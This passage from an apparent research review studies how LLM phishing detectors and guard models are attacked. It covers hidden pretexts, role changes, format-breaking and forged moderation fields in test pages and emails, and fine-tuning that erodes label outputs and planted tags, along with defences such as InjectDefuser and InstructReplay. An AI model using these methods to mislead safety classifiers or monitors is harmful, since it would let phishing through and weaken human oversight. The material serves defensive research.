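### Evidence from real phishing

Phishers have begun to write text aimed at AI systems, but there is little evidence so far that this gets them past detectors. Koide and colleagues searched urlscan.io, a service that scans and archives web pages, for malicious sites containing typical injection phrases and found no clear cases.

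IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* covers a related email tactic that the email security company Sublime Security described in May 2026. Phishers padded their emails with harmless text in a font too small to see, including a sportswear newsletter and an entire romance novel. The padding contains no instructions and would presumably work by making the whole email look harmless. An engineer at Sublime had counted a few dozen cases in one week but hadn't seen the tactic succeed.

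Mascellino (October 2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails with hidden instructions aimed at assistants that summarise mail for users, rather than the filters that decide whether to deliver it. Microsoft (2026) found a large campaign that used invisible characters known from prompt injection research, but only to split words such as "funding" so that email filters wouldn't recognise them. For now, therefore, how well injection works against a phishing detector has to be tested in experiments.

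### A test with 2,000 login pages

Koide and colleagues built imitation login pages for 10 well-known brands, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They inserted each of their 25 messages at 8 positions in each page, which gave 2,000 pages. The positions included the title, code comments, an invisible element, text nearly the same color as the background, and tiny print drawn as an image. Each model received the page's code, a screenshot and a web address with a random, meaningless domain name. It had to return a JSON record with an "is_phishing" field, whose correct value was always "true".

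The experiment compared three prompts. The minimal prompt contained only the question of whether the page was phishing and a request for the record. The detailed prompt included instructions for checking the domain, the appearance and the code. The third was part of InjectDefuser, the paper's own defence. Without injected text, every model answered correctly in all five trials per brand with each prompt, so the failures below very probably come from the injections.

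| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast (without reasoning) | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% |

The figures are attack success rates, so lower is better for the defender. More detailed instructions helped GPT-5 greatly, but Grok 4 Fast did worse with them. Koide and colleagues suggest that Grok treated the injected text as part of its task. Model size didn't reliably predict resistance either, as the smaller Gemma resisted better than Llama with all three prompts.

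Pretexts, which give a plausible excuse, were the most effective type overall. With the minimal prompt, they succeeded on 58.3% of pages against GPT-5 and 97.3% against Grok. The detailed prompt lists more things to check, but with it the success rate against Grok rose to 99.8%.

Models also followed hidden text in the code more readily than text they had to read from the rendered page. Llama failed on 98.6% of pages with a message in a script or comment, compared with 63.2% for near-background text. GPT-5 failed on 5.2% of pages with near-background text. Gemma's apparent resistance to text in images may mean that it couldn't read that text well, in which case a model that reads images better could be easier to attack this way.

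Koide and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound for less famous brands, because models know the real domains of companies like Amazon and can easily spot an imitation. That argument is reasonable, but the test pages may also have made some attacks easier. They were simplified templates whose links and scripts pointed to dummy local files, which fits the claim that a page is only a demo. In one failure, GPT-5 cited the harmless local links as a reason to believe that claim. A working phishing page, with a form that sends passwords to a stranger's server, would contradict it more clearly.

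Plain reassurance seems much less effective than a pretext. In *An Empirical Assessment of LLM-Based Approaches to Malicious Webpage Detection*, Mak, Gniewkowski and colleagues added a sentence describing the site as safe and tested five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 108 malicious and 110 harmless pages. When the models saw both address and content and reasoned step by step, their average detection rate rose from 65% to 74% with the added sentence, but the share of harmless pages they correctly passed fell from 83% to 73%.

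When the models saw only the web address, reassuring words in it lowered GPT-4o-mini's detection rate from 82% to 50% but raised that of Llama 3.1 70B from 51% to 68%. An unprompted claim to be safe is a bit suspicious, which may be why Mak and colleagues found such different effects from Koide and colleagues. But Mak and colleagues used only one sentence and about 200 pages, so we can't conclude much about injection in general from their study.

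### Wrong verdicts and missing verdicts

The success rates in the table combine false labels and off-label output. If y is the value that the program reads from the "is_phishing" field, it can be true, false or null, where null means missing or invalid. Koide and colleagues count every page with y ≠ true as a successful attack:

attack success rate = share with y = false + share with y = null

GPT-5's 39.9% therefore includes any refusals, API errors and barks, as well as the pages it called legitimate. An answer of "unknown" would also count, since the InjectDefuser prompt allows that conclusion even though the field takes only true or false.

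Koide and colleagues don't split the totals by outcome, but they give enough results by attack type for a rough estimate. Each message appears on 80 pages, so the 5 pretexts account for 400 pages, the 8 role changes for 640 and the 4 safety triggers for 320. Multiplying by GPT-5's success rates with the minimal prompt gives this breakdown of its 797 failures:

| Type of attack | Pages | Success rate | Failures | Share of all failures |
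|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretext | 400 | 58.3% | 233 | 29% |
| Role change | 640 | 35.6% | 228 | 29% |
| Safety trigger | 320 | 15.9% | 51 | 6% |
| Format change or flooding | 640 | 44.5% | 285 | 36% |

The last row is 797 minus the sum of the other rows. Attacks on the verdict therefore caused about 58% of GPT-5's failures, and attacks on the output about 42%.

If the developers had used constrained decoding to allow only "true" or "false", most of the 461 failures from pretexts and role changes would have remained, since "false" is a valid answer. Those failures make up 23% of all pages. Some of the other 336 would have become correct answers, as in the police dog case, where GPT-5 had clearly recognised the phishing, and others would have become "false". So the restriction might have lowered the attack's success rate from 39.9%, but probably not much below 23%.

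This estimate assumes that each attack caused the failure it was designed for, which wasn't always true. Flooding sometimes made models overlook the mismatched domain, and one pretext against GPT-5 with InjectDefuser produced a malformed record instead of a false label.

A smaller experiment distinguishes the types of failure more clearly. Koide and colleagues left the pages unchanged and put 5 messages into 4 parts of the web address for each of the 10 brands, for 200 cases in total. With the minimal prompt, GPT-5 failed on 40 of them (20%). All 40 contained the same well-known injection phrase, and each time GPT-5 refused to answer rather than giving a false label. A mail program that holds emails the model doesn't label would therefore have stopped all 40 attacks, while one that delivers such emails would have let them through.

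Grok failed on 33.5% of the same cases, mainly because the provider's content filter treated that phrase as an attempted jailbreak and returned an error. It also accepted some of the security-training excuses. Llama failed on 22%, mostly by returning false labels. Gemma failed on none of them, though it failed on most of the pages with injected code when given the same prompt. Two detectors with similar success rates can therefore need different repairs. Grok's operator could start by changing how errors are handled, but that would do little for Llama.

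Models can also fail when their task is only one step in a larger system. The detectors PhishLLM and KnowPhish prompt a model to answer only A or B to whether a page requires a login. Koide and colleagues tested this step on 40 screenshots containing text close to the background color. GPT-5 failed on 20%, Llama on 25%, Grok on 7.5% and Gemma on 2.5%. Some models chose the wrong letter because the page claimed to be for research or education. Others answered in Esperanto or as a dog instead of giving a letter, which constrained decoding would have prevented.

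KnowPhish and another detector, PhishAgent, also ask a model to name the brand on the page. GPT-5 got this wrong in 12.5% of cases, sometimes by returning the name of a made-up university or company from the hidden text. A later check that compares the brand with the domain would then look up the wrong organisation, even if the rest of the software worked correctly.

### What InjectDefuser adds

InjectDefuser combines changes to the prompt, a lookup of genuine brand domains and a check of the finished output. The prompt puts the page's code between markers that contain a random identifier, so the phisher can't guess the closing marker and pretend the page has ended. It includes instructions to treat everything between the markers as untrusted, ignore any commands there, and reject excuses such as research or education. It also lists the parts of the web address separately, which makes it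 easier to tell when a reassuring word is in the path or subdomain rather than the registered domain.

For the lookup, a small model extracts a brand name from the page's title and description tags. The software searches a database for brands with similar names and adds their genuine domains to the prompt. If a page imitates Microsoft, for example, the detector can compare the page's address with Microsoft's genuine domains, which a phisher can't change by editing the page. But the phisher writes the title and description, so they could try to steer the search to another brand or prevent a match.

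Koide and colleagues built the database from the same 10 brands they used in the test. A company that deploys the defence would need a much larger list and would have to keep it up to date.

The final check validates the record's fields, data types and permitted values. It corrects small errors and flags serious ones as possible injections. It can't correct a well-formed record with a wrong value.

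With InjectDefuser, attacks against GPT-5 succeeded on only 5 of 2,000 pages, and all 5 failures were malformed records. If the program held those pages for review, none of the 2,000 would pass as legitimate. Grok still failed on 26.1% of pages, Gemma on 36.7% and Llama on 61.7%. These failures are reported without a breakdown by outcome, so holding malformed output for review might remove many of them or only a few.

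The models also differed in how often their explanations explicitly mentioned an injection. GPT-5 did so in 871 explanations, Grok in 734, Gemma in 99 and Llama in 3. A model can reject an injection without mentioning it, but Llama's low count fits its poor results. The same warnings in the prompt help far more with a model that reliably follows them.

Koide and colleagues didn't test the parts of InjectDefuser separately. They argue that the layers depend on one another, so removing one would create an unrealistic system. The results therefore don't show how much output validation contributes. For pretexts against GPT-5, where attack success fell from 58.3% to 0.3%, validation probably contributed very little, because a false "not phishing" verdict passes every format check. Most of that reduction must have come from the prompt and the lookup. For format changes, validation could have helped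 by repairing small errors. If it only flagged a broken record, though, the page still counted as a successful attack. The score therefore understates validation's benefit to an operator who holds flagged pages.

Strong warnings could also make a model too suspicious. Koide and colleagues point out that it might mistake ordinary text on a legitimate site for an injection and call the site phishing, and they included the brand lookup partly to prevent this. But the right answer for every page in their test was "phishing", so a model that always gave that answer would have scored perfectly, and the results don't show how many legitimate sites the defence would block.

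The overhead that the researchers measured is small. With GPT-5, the defence took about 3 seconds of an average 14.7 seconds per site and added at least 573 tokens to the prompt, at a cost of roughly $0.0007. Treating every refusal or error as phishing would take almost no work to implement and would stop the attacks that rely on them, but Koide and colleagues warn that unrelated system faults would then block legitimate sites.

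### Forged verdicts against a model with fixed answers

Even when the output constraint is perfectly enforced, the phisher still controls much of the input. Because the restriction preserves the ratio between the two labels' probabilities, any change the phisher's text makes to that ratio carries through to the final answer. For the parcel email, the model gave "phishing" 0.70 and "legitimate" 0.25, which become 74% and 26% after the restriction. If a hidden pretext swapped the two values, the detector would report "legitimate" at 74%. The label mass would still be 0.95, so a check for low label mass would not catch the change.

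If the hidden text instead triggers a refusal, the model might give "phishing" a probability of 0.014 and "legitimate" 0.005. The ratio is still 2.8 to 1, so the restricted detector gives "phishing" a probability of 74% and the attack fails. The restriction works here because the hidden text made both labels less likely without changing their ratio. Neither phishers nor defenders can count on hidden text having only this effect.

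In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of restriction on JEV, a commercial system made by TypeSafe AI. A developer defines a question and a list of possible answers, and JEV returns a probability for each answer. It generates no text, so it can't refuse in prose, change the record format or answer in another language. For phishing detection, the permitted answers were "phishing" and "legitimate", and Li and colleagues counted an email as flagged if JEV gave "phishing" a probability of at least 0.5.

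JEV was tested on the same 100 phishing emails and 100 harmless ones as two OpenAI models, three GLM models and Llama Guard 3, a guard model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Without an attack, JEV flagged 62 of the phishing emails and none of the harmless ones.

Li and colleagues then added forged fields to the data that JEV received alongside each email. JEV returned a valid answer every time, but 19% of the emails it had previously flagged got through when the fields indicated that a moderation check had found the content safe. A forged result from an earlier moderation service got 24% through, and both forgeries together got 29% through.

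| System | Phishing flagged without attack | Share of flagged emails let through with both forgeries | Phishing still flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 62% | 29% | about 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64% | 33% | about 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61% | 28% | about 44% |
| Three GLM models | 77–81% | 8–11% | about 69–75% |

The last column is the first multiplied by the share that didn't get through. The OpenAI and GLM models both generate text, but the OpenAI model did about as badly as JEV and the GLM model did much better. In this test, the choice of model mattered more than whether it could write freely. The percentages for JEV are rough because they come from 62 emails, and the 95% confidence interval for the combined forgery runs from 18% to 40%. But JEV's decisions never changed when Li and colleagues sent it the same phishing-task emails again without an attack, so the changes under attack weren't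 random.

The share of emails that got past JEV depended on what the forged field claimed. A field that marked the email as passing a spam check got 10% of emails through, and one that reported no threat got 13% through. Fields that claimed only that an administrator had approved the message, or that imitated a system instruction, got 3% to 5% through. JEV seems to have treated the forged verdicts as evidence about the email rather than as orders. A defence that checks only for commands could miss these verdicts.

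A real phisher would need a way to create such fields. If the mail program puts the entire email into one properly escaped text field, anything the phisher writes stays inside it. But some programs might also pass on email headers, and a sender can add headers that resemble spam-check results. Li and colleagues' results apply most directly to a program that passes those headers to the model as separate, trusted data. Removing the headers, or accepting verdicts only from the company's own systems, would block this route without changing the model.

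When JEV had to decide whether requests to a chatbot were harmful, none of the eight forgeries of the same kind got a blocked request through. Li and colleagues think that JEV does better when it can check for one clear feature, such as a request for illegal help, than when it has to weigh a sender, links, urgency and tone together. JEV may also have been less certain about the phishing emails, so that a smaller shift would change its answer. On the chatbot task, only 5 of the 79 requests it had flagged were within 0.2 of the blocking threshold by Li and colleagues' measure, so the forgeries usually had to cause a larger shift. These explanations are hard to separate with only one phishing collection.

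Low confidence could give operators some protection. For a question with n answers, JEV calculates confidence from the highest probability p_max:

confidence = (n × p_max − 1) / (n − 1)

If there are two possible answers and the more likely one has a probability of 0.6, the confidence is only 0.2, and the operator could send the email to a person for review. In the chatbot test, Li and colleagues' strongest attack got 7 flagged requests through. All 7 had low confidence in a separate severity score, so a rule that sent low-confidence cases to a person would have caught them. Li and colleagues did not run that check on phishing, where the forgeries worked better.

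The largest effect came from adding a sentence to each email saying it was a training example, not a real attack. Llama Guard 3 had flagged only 52 of the 100 phishing emails without the sentence. With the sentence added, it missed 62% of those 52, leaving about 20 flagged. JEV still flagged every email it had flagged before, although it and Llama Guard 3 both return answers from fixed sets. The OpenAI and GLM models missed between 0% and 28% of the emails they had flagged.

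Training a model for safety doesn't guarantee protection from such excuses, and can even have the opposite effect. In a separate test with instructions hidden in the output of software tools, Li and colleagues tried a similar sentence on Prompt Guard 2, Meta's small classifier for recognising injections. Its detection rate rose from 66% to 100%, presumably because it had learned to treat remarks about the input as a sign of attack. Llama Guard 3 had learned to look for harmful content, so it probably rated an email that claims to be a teaching example as less harmful.

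## How fine-tuning pulls a model away from its labels

Fine-tuning can do lasting damage to a detector, unlike text hidden in an email. An attacker can fine-tune the model on emails paired with answers outside the label set, such as refusals or chatty remarks. Training makes these answers more probable, and because probabilities add up to 1, the added probability comes from the labels.

### One training step

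If z(v) is the model's score, or logit, for token v, the token's probability when nothing is blocked is

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w)) over all tokens w

If the next token in the training example is k, the loss is −log p(k). Substituting the formula for p(k) gives

loss = −z(k) + log Σ exp(z(w))

The gradient tells the trainer how the loss changes as each score changes. The second term contributes p(v) for every token, and the first contributes −1 for the target k alone. The result is the predicted probability minus the target:

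∂loss / ∂z(v) = p(v) − t(v), where t(v) is 1 for v = k and 0 otherwise

Training then moves each score against the gradient by a step size η:

new z(v) = z(v) − η · (p(v) − t(v))

The target's score therefore rises by η · (1 − p(k)), which is largest when the target's probability is very low. Every other token's score falls in proportion to its current probability. If the model assigns a high probability to "phishing" for an email, a step towards a refusal lowers the score of "phishing" far more than that of "legitimate".

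### A toy model with three outcomes

Suppose a model can produce only three outputs for the parcel email: "phishing", "legitimate" and "other text", with scores of 4, 2 and 0. The label mass is 0.98. An attacker trains the model on this email with "other text" as the target and η = 1. The first step lowers the score of "phishing" by 0.87 and that of "legitimate" by 0.12, and raises that of "other text" by 0.98. The table shows three such steps. Its last column gives the probability of "phishing" when the software blocks "other text".

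| Steps | Scores | "phishing" | "legitimate" | "other text" | "phishing" with other text blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00, 2.00, 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 3.13, 1.88, 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 2.42, 1.68, 1.90 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 1.94, 1.45, 2.61 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

After three steps, an unrestricted detector that always picks the most probable output gives no label, while a restricted detector still outputs "phishing", but with less confidence.

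More steps of this kind would never reverse the restricted verdict. Each one narrows the gap between the two labels' scores by p(phishing) − p(legitimate), which equals the label mass times tanh(gap / 2). This reduction is always less than half the gap, so the gap shrinks (from 2.00 to 1.25, 0.74 and then 0.49) but can't reach zero. To reverse the verdict, the attacker has to train on the false label itself. Two steps towards "legitimate" are enough here and leave the label mass at about 0.98.

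A weaker verdict can be enough to let the email through. If the operator quarantines mail only when the restricted probability of "phishing" is at least 0.7, the parcel email reaches the inbox after two fine-tuning steps.

Starting with a higher label mass doesn't help much. If "other text" starts with a probability of one in a million, it takes ten steps instead of three to pass one half. By then, the restricted probability of "phishing" has fallen to about 50.1%, because the probabilities of the two labels converge during most of those steps, while "other text" is still negligible. A detector that rarely produces text outside its label set could therefore lose nearly all its confidence before an operator sees many such outputs.

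### What the toy leaves out

The toy adjusts three scores for one email. A real trainer adjusts weights, and the model uses the same weights for every email. Training on email a therefore also changes the scores for email b, even if b is not in the training set. For a small step, the change is approximately

change in z for b ≈ −η · K(b, a) · (p − t for a)

where K(b, a) measures how strongly the two emails' scores depend on the same weights. In the toy, K is the identity matrix for the parcel email and zero for every other email. In a network, neither is true. An attacker can therefore cause refusals on emails they have never seen, but can't easily control which ones.

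Because the weights are shared, fine-tuning on off-label answers could also flip the restricted verdict. For example, if the attacker trains the model to give answers such as "This message looks fine to me," the score of "legitimate" could also rise, since the model probably represents related words in similar ways. The restricted answer could then become false even though the training data contains no false label from the set.

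Some evidence suggests that security classifiers reuse existing parts of a network in this way. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) traced a security model's classifications to a group of attention components in layer 12 that it had inherited from Llama. Fine-tuning, which used ordinary security data rather than hostile examples, concentrated and specialised this structure instead of building a new one. The model improved on the kinds of input it had trained on but became sensitive to changes in the input, such as letter case and prompt wording, which gave attackers new ways to evade it.

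Real answers also have more than one token. A refusal of 30 tokens gives the trainer 30 predictions to correct, and only the first competes directly with a one-word label. If the trainer averages the loss over the answer, as many do, the first token gets a thirtieth of the weight. Short off-label answers may therefore reduce label mass more per example than long ones. Real step sizes are tiny, and an attacker's examples may be mixed with correctly labelled emails that push the labels back up. The toy example therefore shows the direction of the effect, but not how many hostile examples an attack would need.

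### Ordinary facts can damage instruction following

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at following a required format even when nobody intends it to. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three small instruction-following models with 3 to 4 billion parameters (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini). They trained each model separately on engineering and biomedicine, with 9,600 question-answer pairs per subject, which gave six fine-tuned models. The biomedical questions came from articles published online between May and August 2026, after all three models were released, so most of those facts should have been new to the models.

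The training was one short pass through the data, with 300 steps of 32 examples each. The models learned some of the facts, and their accuracy on the test questions rose by about 15 percentage points. But their scores on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, fell by 44.9 points on average. In the worst case, SmolLM3 fell from 71% to 9% after training on biomedicine.

The damage varied a lot with the type of instruction. These pass rates are averages over the six settings, and the last column is for the remedy that Shi and colleagues propose:

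| Type of instruction | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning | With InstructReplay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 59.4% | 48.4% | 61.5% |
| Format, such as sections, lists or JSON | 89.8% | 35.2% | 90.7% |
| Required opening or ending | 89.7% | 12.8% | 88.5% |
| Required content, such as a postscript | 100.0% | 23.6% | 94.4% |
| Combinations, such as giving two answers | 72.9% | 10.4% | 60.4% |
| Language of the answer | 100.0% | 33.3% | 83.3% |
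| Letter case | 84.1% | 63.8% | 83.3% |
| Keywords | 81.8% | 50.8% | 78.4% |
| Punctuation | 90.5% | 81.0% | 86.9% |

Some rows are based on few instructions, and the language row has only five per model. The drop in format-following is better supported, with 36 instructions per model.

Much of the change came from the short training answers, which averaged about 30 tokens. The original models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340. After fine-tuning, the median answer on IFEval shrank from 190 words to 20. When asked for a letter to a friend entirely in lower case, the original SmolLM3 wrote 155 words and followed the rule. The fine-tuned version wrote one sentence, which began with a capital letter.

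This limits what we can conclude from the study about phishing classifiers. Models that drift towards short answers might still follow an instruction to answer in one word, or even follow it more often. A detector that must return a JSON record with several fields seems more vulnerable, since format was one of the categories that fell most. An attacker could also presumably push the model towards longer answers by choosing long ones for the training set.

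The study's closest measure of off-label output comes from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. The scoring program couldn't extract a result from 45% of answers, up from 6%. An unreadable answer could still contain correct reasoning, as with the phishing detectors that skipped their verdicts, so the 36-point fall on this benchmark probably overstates the loss of reasoning ability.

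LoRA reduced both the damage and the learning. Scores on the study's five benchmarks fell by an average of 13.7 points with LoRA and 28.1 with full fine-tuning, while the gain on the new facts was 5.1 points with LoRA and 15.2 with full fine-tuning. An owner who wants to add knowledge would not think the reduced damage was worth the lost learning, but an attacker who only wants to disrupt the format might not care how much the model learns.

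### Why multiple-choice scores barely changed

The same fine-tuned models lost only 0.4 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Shi and colleagues scored it by comparing the probabilities of the four answer options, as a detector can do with its labels. A change in the model's writing style therefore can't make an answer unreadable, and the score changes only if a different option becomes the most probable.

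Shi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mainly changed how the models respond and had far less effect on the knowledge that such a comparison tests. This fits the toy model, where the labels lose probability long before their order could change. However, MMLU differs from the other benchmarks in its questions as well as its scoring, because most of its questions don't need the long answers that reasoning and programming problems do. A stronger test would score the same questions both ways.

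One of the study's control experiments measured label mass directly. The researchers fine-tuned SmolLM3 on the new facts mixed with general instructions and the answers that came with a public dataset. Many of that dataset's answers to academic questions began with an empty reasoning block, which SmolLM3 learned to imitate. On MMLU, the four options then had a total probability of 0.83 or 0.84, depending on the training subject, compared with 0.99 for the original model. Most of the remaining probability went to formatting marks and tokens that end the answer.

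That loss of label mass can't by itself change which option ranks first, yet SmolLM3's MMLU score fell by 18.2 points in one setting and 12.3 in the other. When Shi and colleagues removed the empty blocks from the training data and trained again, the model stopped producing them, but its MMLU score stayed far below the original. Some other effect of the dataset's answers, which the experiment didn't identify, had changed the order of the options.

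The reverse happened in another run, where SmolLM3's accuracy on MMLU fell 4.6 points even though the four options kept nearly all the probability. The operator of a phishing filter should therefore track label mass and accuracy separately, since a good value for one is little evidence of a good value for the other.

### Training the model to keep its old answers

The remedy, also called InstructReplay, adds a second set of examples to the training. Before fine-tuning, the original model answers 9,600 general instructions once. Each training step then combines 32 examples of new facts with 32 of these saved answers, and the trainer penalises the model for moving away from the original's token probabilities on the saved answers. At each position in a saved answer, the gradient of this penalty is

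p(v) − p₀(v)

where p₀ is the original model's probability. It has the same form as the gradient in the toy, but the target is now the old distribution instead of a single token.

With this addition, the average decline across the five benchmarks fell from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the models learned the new facts about as well as before. The IFEval score fell by only 2.6 points. Shi and colleagues trained their method and its two strongest competitors three times in every setting, and InstructReplay had the best balance of learning and forgetting in 35 of 36 direct comparisons.

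The choice of prompts for the penalty mattered a great deal. The researchers applied the same kind of penalty in three places:

- On the answers to the new factual questions, where IFEval still fell by 43.3 points.
- On text that the original model had generated without any instruction, where it fell by 14.2 points.
- On the original model's answers to general instructions, where it fell by 2.6 points.

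This is also good evidence that training effects spread through shared weights. The saved instructions didn't include the test questions, but the penalty on those instructions still preserved behaviour on the test questions. Protection can therefore spread beyond the examples it was applied to, just as harmful training can spread to emails outside the training set.

The penalty works less well where the new data directly contradict the old behaviour. Suppose the parcel email were among the saved prompts while an attacker trained the same email towards "other text". With the study's penalty weight of 0.25, training would settle where

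(p − t) + 0.25 · (p − p₀) = 0

Solving this gives "other text" a probability of 0.80, "phishing" 0.17 and "legitimate" 0.02. The label mass would still fall to 0.20, but the two labels would return to their original ratio, so a restricted detector would again report "phishing" at 88%. In this toy example, at least, the penalty preserves the restricted verdict much better than it preserves the format.

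The trainer also has to choose to use InstructReplay, and somebody who controls the whole process can leave it out. It suits an owner who retrains in good faith and doesn't want to damage the filter, or perhaps a provider that adds the saved answers to its customers' training jobs. Shi and colleagues tested it only on models of about 4 billion parameters, with short training runs, and did not test whether it preserves safety behaviour such as refusing harmful requests.

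### Planted tags under hostile training

The facts in that study were harmless. *Paladin* (NDSS security conference, 2026) tested whether an output pattern survives training by someone with bad intentions, using models that write phishing emails rather than models that detect them. The researchers trained open models to mark their phishing emails in a way a mail filter could recognise, then fine-tuned these models as a criminal vendor might.

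The experiment combined two kinds of trigger with two kinds of tag. The explicit trigger is the phrase "phishing email" in the user's request, and the implicit trigger is a request that describes such an email without using the phrase. The explicit tag is a zero-width space, which is an invisible character, after "Dear" or "Subject". The implicit tag is a pattern of small changes in word choice, which a program detects by comparing how probable the text is under the marked model and under the original model.

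The researchers did the hostile training using LoRA with a rank of 8 and made five passes through 250 phishing emails without tags. The table gives the share of phishing emails that the filter recognised by their tags, with Llama 2 as the writing model. The ranges in the table cover the four LoRA ranks, from 32 to 256, that the researchers used to plant the tags.

| Trigger | Tag | Recognised before hostile training | Effect of hostile training |
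|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Zero-width space | 99.3–99.8% | Fell by more than 30% |
| Implicit | Zero-width space | 47.6–52.3% | Largely unaffected |
| Explicit | Word choice | 71.0–76.5% | Largely unaffected |
| Implicit | Word choice | 74.8–84.5% | Largely unaffected |

The gradient helps explain the large drop. In the hostile emails, an ordinary character follows "Dear", so training on each email lowers the probability of the zero-width space exactly where the tag belongs. The word-choice tag is spread over many positions, and an ordinary email conflicts with it at only some of them. The researchers similarly suggest that the word-choice tag is more resilient because its changes are subtle.

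That can't be the full explanation, because the zero-width space also survived when the trigger was implicit. The model had learned that combination badly and used the tag only about half the time, so there was less of the behavior to lose. The hostile examples may also have weakened the link with the phrase "phishing email" in particular.

If these results carry over to classifiers, the fragile combination is probably the closest comparison. A label, like the zero-width space, occupies one or two tokens in a predictable place, so off-label training examples contradict it directly. The attack on *Paladin*'s tags was also mild, since the emails weren't chosen to remove them. The researchers acknowledge that vendors who know about the tags can easily train them away.

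The same study also measured how far a trained pattern spreads to new wording. The researchers trained Llama 2 to add the zero-width space in response to the explicit trigger phrase, then requested phishing emails without using the phrase. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model tagged at most 14% of the emails, and under 2% at three of the four LoRA ranks. After training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, it tagged between 44% and 92%.

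Llama 3 reached 82% to 99% with preference training, but it also tagged more than 80% of harmless emails, so much of its apparent success came from tagging nearly everything. An attacker who trains a phishing filter to refuse certain emails could similarly find that the refusals appear only for wording close to the training examples, or that they spread to ordinary mail, where the operator would soon notice them.

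### Direct evidence on phishing classifiers

No published experiment seems to have fine-tuned a phishing or spam classifier on hostile data and then counted its off-label outputs.

Such an experiment would need a careful baseline, measured before the hostile training, because small models can fail without any attack and an experimenter could easily blame the attack for those failures. *Improving Phishing Email Detection Performance of Small Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to answer only "Phishing" or "Safe". The models often broke the format, and many strongly favoured one of the two words whatever the email said. The researchers suspect that one-word answers are too unlike the open-ended text the models learned from, and they added explanations to the training examples.

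Other studies have measured only how often a model picks the wrong label, not how often it answers outside the label set. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) ran what it calls cross-dataset poisoning attacks, which train a model on one collection of messages and test it on another. GPT-2 trained on the LingSpam collection missed 27% of the spam in Enron emails after one pass through the training data and 32% after two, although its training loss kept falling. False alarms dropped from 27% to 11% at the same time. This shows that a filter can start letting more spam through without any hostile examples.

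Ordinary email collections may also contain text that works like an attack. Bobe and colleagues used their fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B to look for passages that could manipulate a language model. It flagged 265 of 3,727 emails in a collection of modern phishing and 242 emails, about 4%, in the Enron collection. They argue that training on such data taught their classifier to associate instructions and unusual formatting with legitimate mail. These counts are rough, since the model that flagged the emails was one of the models under study, and much of the flagged Enron text was simply informal. If the argument is right, the classifier would label some phishing emails "legitimate", an error that a count of off-label outputs would miss.

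## What fine-tuning did to three safety classifiers

The closest evidence comes from guard models, which do much the same job as a phishing filter. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three of them on entirely harmless data: IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0 (2 billion parameters), Meta's Llama Guard 3 (8 billion), and WildGuard, an open model based on Mistral 7B.

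The researchers trained on 2,000 random examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers. They used LoRA with a rank of 8 and made three passes through the data, or roughly 190 weight updates. They meant this to imitate a company adapting its guard to a specialised field. But such a company would probably train on messages labelled safe or unsafe, while Alpaca's answers are ordinary text. Nearly every example therefore pulls probability away from the labels, as in the gradient account above, so the experiment resembles an off-label attack more than routine maintenance.

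Hossain and colleagues then gave each model 20 harmful prompts and sorted the outputs by keyword. A "refusal" explicitly declined the request, "compliance" supplied harmful content, and everything else counted as "ambiguous". They propose a defence called FW-SSR.

| Model | Version | Refusal | Compliance | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | Original | 85% | 0% | 15% |
| | Fine-tuned | 0% | 0% | 100% |
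| | Fine-tuned with FW-SSR | 75% | 5% | 20% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Original | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| | Fine-tuned | 15% | 10% | 75% |
| | Fine-tuned with FW-SSR | 25% | 10% | 65% |
| WildGuard | Original | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| | Fine-tuned | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| | Fine-tuned with FW-SSR | 20% | 0% | 80% |

Granite Guardian refused 17 of the 20 prompts before fine-tuning and none afterward. Hossain and colleagues conclude that harmless fine-tuning can remove all of a guard's protection.

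### What the keywords counted

The Llama Guard 3 results cast doubt on this test. Before any fine-tuning, the model refused only one prompt in 20, and 90% of its outputs were ambiguous. Yet Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, read the same model's verdicts directly from its label tokens and found that it flagged 94% of 647 bluntly worded harmful requests. The difference in prompts can hardly explain such a gap. More likely, Llama Guard 3 answered "unsafe", as it should, and the keyword search didn't recognise this as a refusal.

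An output classed as "ambiguous" can therefore still contain a valid label. A refusal in prose is off-label output for a guard model, so the test may have rewarded the wrong behaviour. Hossain and colleagues describe Granite's outputs after fine-tuning as incoherent and off-topic, which would make them off-label too, but they don't count how many contained a valid label.

Guard models can produce output outside their label set even without extra fine-tuning. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, a later model in the same family, answered harmful prompts instead of labelling them in 11.1% of cases, and Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6%.

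Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, use a more direct check. They compare the scores of the "safe" and "unsafe" tokens at the point where the verdict should appear, and report the label mass there. They began reporting label mass after a mistake. One guard puts two line breaks before its verdict, and when they read the scores too early, they got a block rate of zero for a model that blocks almost everything. The label mass at that earlier position was close to zero, which revealed the error. The same check on the fine-tuned Granite model would show whether it had stopped giving labels or the keywords had missed them.

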